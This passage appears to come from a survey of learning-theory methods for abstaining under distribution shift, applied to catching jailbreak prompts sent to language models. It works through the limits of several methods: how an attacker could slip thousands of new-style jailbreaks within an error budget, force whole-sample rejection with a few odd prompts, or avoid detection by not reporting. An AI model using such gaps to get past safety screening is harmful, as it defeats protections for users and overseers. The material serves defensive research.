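|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 2 | 7.6% | 0.9% |
| 80-bit adaptors | at most 80 | 48% | 5.8% |
| Networks with seven billion weights | typically billions | vacuous | vacuous |

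Both limits hold even if the attacker has seen h, the training data and the algorithm before choosing the deployment prompts. The attacker also can't make the system reject more than a fraction ε of ordinary prompts. Learning without shift has a faster rate, of order d/n, but Goldwasser and colleagues prove that √(d/n) is the best possible rate for PQ learning in general.

### What the guarantee costs

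When models have billions of weights, some rival model can usually disagree with h on every deployment prompt, as a flexible enough critic could in Mishra and Liu's method. Rejectron would then reject the whole deployment sample in its first round, even if the distribution had not shifted.

Small adaptors avoid this. If we count the 2⁸⁰ possible files directly instead of using the VC dimension, the 5.8% in the table falls to about 0.75%. But the proof requires one adaptor that labels every prompt correctly in both training and deployment, and Lamb and colleagues' compressed judges made errors on at least 13% of test examples on every benchmark. Goldwasser and colleagues show that if the best judge in the class has an error rate of η on both distributions, no method can guarantee that both rates are below √(η/8), which is 14% when η = 16%.

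The search in step 2 is also hard, because finding the best rival exactly is intractable even for some simple classes, and gradient descent is not guaranteed to find it. If the search fails, Rejectron stops too early and accepts prompts that h gets wrong.

The guarantee is also hard to use for safety because err is a share of all deployment prompts. With a million prompts and ε = 0.75%, it permits 7,500 errors, so an attacker could send 5,000 jailbreaks in a new style and succeed with every one. A developer could apply the method only to suspicious accounts, where attacks make up more of the traffic, but that leaves fewer prompts and raises ε.

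Refusing all unfamiliar prompts also affects harmless users. Someone who writes in a language missing from the training data may have every request refused. Goldwasser and colleagues warn that uneven rejection can harm groups that the training data underrepresent, and they recommend collecting more diverse data in such cases. Passing unfamiliar prompts to a person would reduce the harm, but larger shifts would mean more prompts to review.

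The developer must also collect the deployment prompts before choosing which to reject, whereas a chat model answers each prompt immediately. A service could run the method on each day's records, flag the answers it should have withheld, and block similar prompts the next day. This would limit later harm but would not undo harm from answers already given.

### Weaker requirements for abstention

Rejectron relies on a learner that finds the best judge even when the labels contain arbitrary errors. Kalai and Kanade (2021), in *Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift*, replace it with a "reliable" learner, which only has to handle errors on one side. They also prove that PQ learning and reliable learning are equivalent, so any PQ learner can serve as a reliable learner. This limits how much easier PQ learning can become, since computer scientists believe reliable learning is intractable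 even for linear classifiers.

In another paper from the same year, *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples*, Kalai and Kanade put a price on abstention. An error costs 1 and an abstention costs α. Their algorithm considers every judge that fits the training data as a possible truth, and chooses the abstentions that make the highest resulting cost as low as possible. In the toy case with α = 0.1, abstaining on the 300 crowded prompts costs as much as 30 errors, and at most eight real errors remain. The expected cost per deployment prompt is at most

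α · TV(D, D′) + 2d·log₂(3n)/n.

With 80-bit adaptors, a million prompts of each kind, α = 0.1 and 30% of traffic in a new style, this comes to 3% + 0.34%. The second term shrinks at the faster d/n rate because the method no longer limits rejections of ordinary prompts separately. If a jailbreak is a thousand times worse than a refusal, α is 0.001 and the first term almost vanishes, but the second term still allows errors on 0.34% of prompts. The theorem again requires the class to contain a perfect judge.

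*Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (Goel, Shetty and colleagues, 2024) reduces the computation needed. Its algorithm searches for a polynomial whose average square is much larger on the deployment sample than on the training data, then rejects the inputs where the square is largest, since nearly all of these come from the shift. It repeats this until no such polynomial remains. This gave the first PQ learners that run in time polynomial in the number of input dimensions p, for fixed ε, for classes such as linear classifiers and small decision trees.

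The training inputs must follow a simple distribution such as a Gaussian, and language does not. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the running time for linear classifiers with imperfect labels is about p to the power 1/ε⁴, so the exponent is 10,000 when ε = 10%.

*Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) gives a recent bound that allows some error everywhere. If some judge in the class has error rates of λ_D in training and λ_D′ in deployment, then

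err ≤ λ_D′ + C · (λ_D + R_D(h)) + ε,

for a constant C above 1. With all three error rates at 1% and C = 2, the limit is 5% plus ε. The term λ_D′ is still unknown without deployment labels.

### Stopping partway through a task

An attacker can spread a jailbreak over several turns, and an agent can do harm over a series of actions. *Learning When to Stop* (Goel et al., 2026) extends PQ learning to these multi-step cases. The learner sees complete records of an expert's situations and actions in the training environment, but only the situations the expert met in the new one.

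SeqRejectron picks a policy that fits the training records and a small set of other policies that also fit them, called validators. The system follows its policy until a validator would act differently, and then stops. The number of validators depends on the error the developer will tolerate, not on the length of the task. This is because, by symmetry, if K validators and one challenger are drawn from the same distribution of policies, the probability that the challenger disagrees with the system's policy before any validator does is at most 1/(K + 1). A game-theoretic argument then extends this to every policy that fits the records, including the expert's own. Running Rejectron separately at each step would require a number of records that grows with the square of the task's length.

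For deterministic policies, the rate is again of order 1/√n. With 2⁸⁰ possible policies and a million records of each kind, the exact theorem guarantees with 95% confidence that unnecessary stops in the training environment affect at most 3.3% of tasks, and that the extra loss before stopping is at most 14% of the maximum. Chat models are random policies because they sample their answers. For random policies, Goel and colleagues prove that the number of labelled records must grow at least as fast as 1/ε³.

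They also analyse a system that hands over to the expert when it stops, which is close to referring a conversation to a person. The guarantee then covers the total cost of the task, so it also limits the damage the system can leave for the expert to deal with. SeqRejectron is so far only theoretical, and it requires records of an expert facing the new attacks. In a conversation, those records would normally contain the expert's replies, so the developer would already have most of the labels.

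### Accepting or rejecting a whole sample

Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2023), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, ask for a single decision about the deployment sample. The learner either rejects it or returns a judge. The decision must satisfy two conditions, each with probability at least 1 − δ:

- **Soundness:** if the learner accepts, the judge's error rate on D′ is at most ε.
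- **Completeness:** if the deployment inputs follow the same distribution as the training inputs, the learner accepts.

Neither condition restricts D′, but the labelling rule must belong to a known class and be the same in training and deployment. If no judge in the class is perfect, the error bound becomes a multiple of the joint error λ, plus ε. Some dependence on λ is provably unavoidable.

The main test compares moments, which are averages of products of input features. The developer computes all moments of up to k features on the deployment sample and rejects the sample if any is far from its training value. Otherwise, the developer fits a polynomial of degree k to the training labels and uses its sign as the judge. This works because the squared difference between two polynomials is also a polynomial, so its average depends only on moments. If the moments match, two polynomials that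 are close on the training data are also close in deployment. The proof also assumes that the true labelling rule lies between two polynomials that are close on average.

A prompt represented by 4,096 numbers has about 12 trillion moments of up to four features. The theorems also assume simple training distributions, as the tolerant algorithms do. Klivans and colleagues prove that, for some classes, any such learner takes time exponential in the number of dimensions, although ordinary learning is faster. *Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues, 2025) gives the first provably efficient algorithms of this kind for neural networks. They run in fully polynomial time only for networks with one hidden layer and a particular activation function, under further conditions on the training data.

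Rejecting a whole sample would mean withdrawing the model or switching it to a stricter mode. Attackers could then disrupt the service with a few strange prompts, because these can change the sample's moments enough to fail the test. The 2024 tolerant algorithms reduce this problem by accepting samples whose total-variation distance from the training distribution is at most of order ε.

### Detecting a shift from a few prompts

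Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan (2022), in *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift*, adapt Rejectron's search for rival classifiers into a practical test called the Detectron. It trains new classifiers to agree with the deployed one on training data and disagree with it on a small deployment sample, then repeats this with fresh samples from D in place of the deployment sample. If disagreement is much easier to achieve on the deployment sample, the test flags harmful shift. To avoid repeating every training example thousands of times, they give each of the m deployment examples a weight of 1/(m + 1).

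The false-alarm rate was set at 5%. With ten tissue images from different hospitals, the Detectron detected the shift in 97% of trials, compared with 42% for the best earlier method. The better version of the test detected a subtler shift, between two sets of photographs, in 35% of trials with ten images and 92% with fifty.

The test's false-alarm rate has a statistical guarantee, but the absence of an alarm does not certify the model, because the test can miss a harmful shift. Ginsberg and colleagues note that the test can fail when the class of models is too limited. They evaluated it on images and medical tables, not on language models. If the tests were independent, a developer who ran one every week at a 5% false-alarm rate would have a 93% chance of at least one false alarm a year, and would need a stricter threshold for each test to lower that chance.

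### Mistake bounds for a sequence of attacks

Online learning theory makes no assumption about where prompts come from. They arrive one at a time, and an attacker may choose each after seeing all the earlier answers. After each prompt, the learner finds out the correct label. Suppose one of a million candidate judges labels every prompt correctly. The table shows what three strategies guarantee, whichever prompts the attacker chooses.

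| Strategy | Most errors | Most abstentions |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the majority of judges not yet proved wrong | 19 | 0 |
| Allow one error | 1 | fewer than 2,000 |
| Abstain whenever the remaining judges disagree | 0 | 999,999 |

Under majority voting, each error eliminates at least half of the remaining judges, so if there are a million to start with, at most one is left after 19 errors. If the system abstains whenever the judges disagree, it makes no errors, but each abstention may eliminate only one judge.

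The middle strategy abstains when at least 1,000 judges support the minority label, so each of these abstentions eliminates at least 1,000 judges. Otherwise it follows the majority. If the majority is wrong, fewer than 1,000 judges remain, and the strategy then abstains at every later disagreement. *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings* (2025) places this kind of strategy between Littlestone's classical model, which has no abstentions, and the "knows what it knows" framework, which permits no errors.

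These limits hold for a 21st jailbreak style and every style after it. For 80-bit adaptors, majority voting would make at most 80 errors in total, but all 80 could come at the start of a new attack, and a single harmful answer could cause serious damage. Majority voting would also require polling 2⁸⁰ judges, which is infeasible. Goldwasser and colleagues note that no such guarantee is possible for some infinite classes, including the intervals of the toy case.

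The practical counterpart is to retrain after every confirmed jailbreak, but that depends on someone reporting it, and successful attackers have no reason to. *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (2025) works with more limited feedback and is designed for language models that may answer "I don't know". The attacker may adapt to everything except the model's current random choice. The method guarantees that the total number of errors above the target grows more slowly than the number of prompts T. If it grew like √T, for example, there could be 100 excess errors after 10,000 prompts and 1,000 after a million. The average error rate approaches the target, but the guarantee doesn't rule out a run of early failures.

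### Certifying again after a shift

Once a developer detects a new style of prompt, they can refuse those prompts or refer them to people while collecting labelled examples. They can then retrain the model and test it on new prompts in that style. A 1% limit on the failure rate requires 300 test prompts with no failures. If the service receives 100 prompts in that style a day, collecting the test set takes three days, plus the time to collect training examples.

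Repeated certification also weakens the overall guarantee. If a developer issues a 95% certificate every month for a year, the chance that at least one of the twelve is wrong could be as high as 46%, even if their errors are independent. Dividing δ among the certificates fixes this, but each then needs a somewhat larger sample.

Huang and colleagues, whose shift bound was discussed earlier, apply a similar cycle to forecasting. Their system measures the mismatch from new inputs before it makes a forecast. After the outcome arrives, it updates a small correction to a frozen model. If the correction is unreliable, a gate reduces its effect and the system falls back on the original forecast. Huang and colleagues found that the method improved accuracy and stability under shift, including for forecasters built on language models, but did not test it on safety. They warn that delayed feedback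 may describe conditions that have passed. With jailbreaks, attackers may have changed style by the time the labels arrive.
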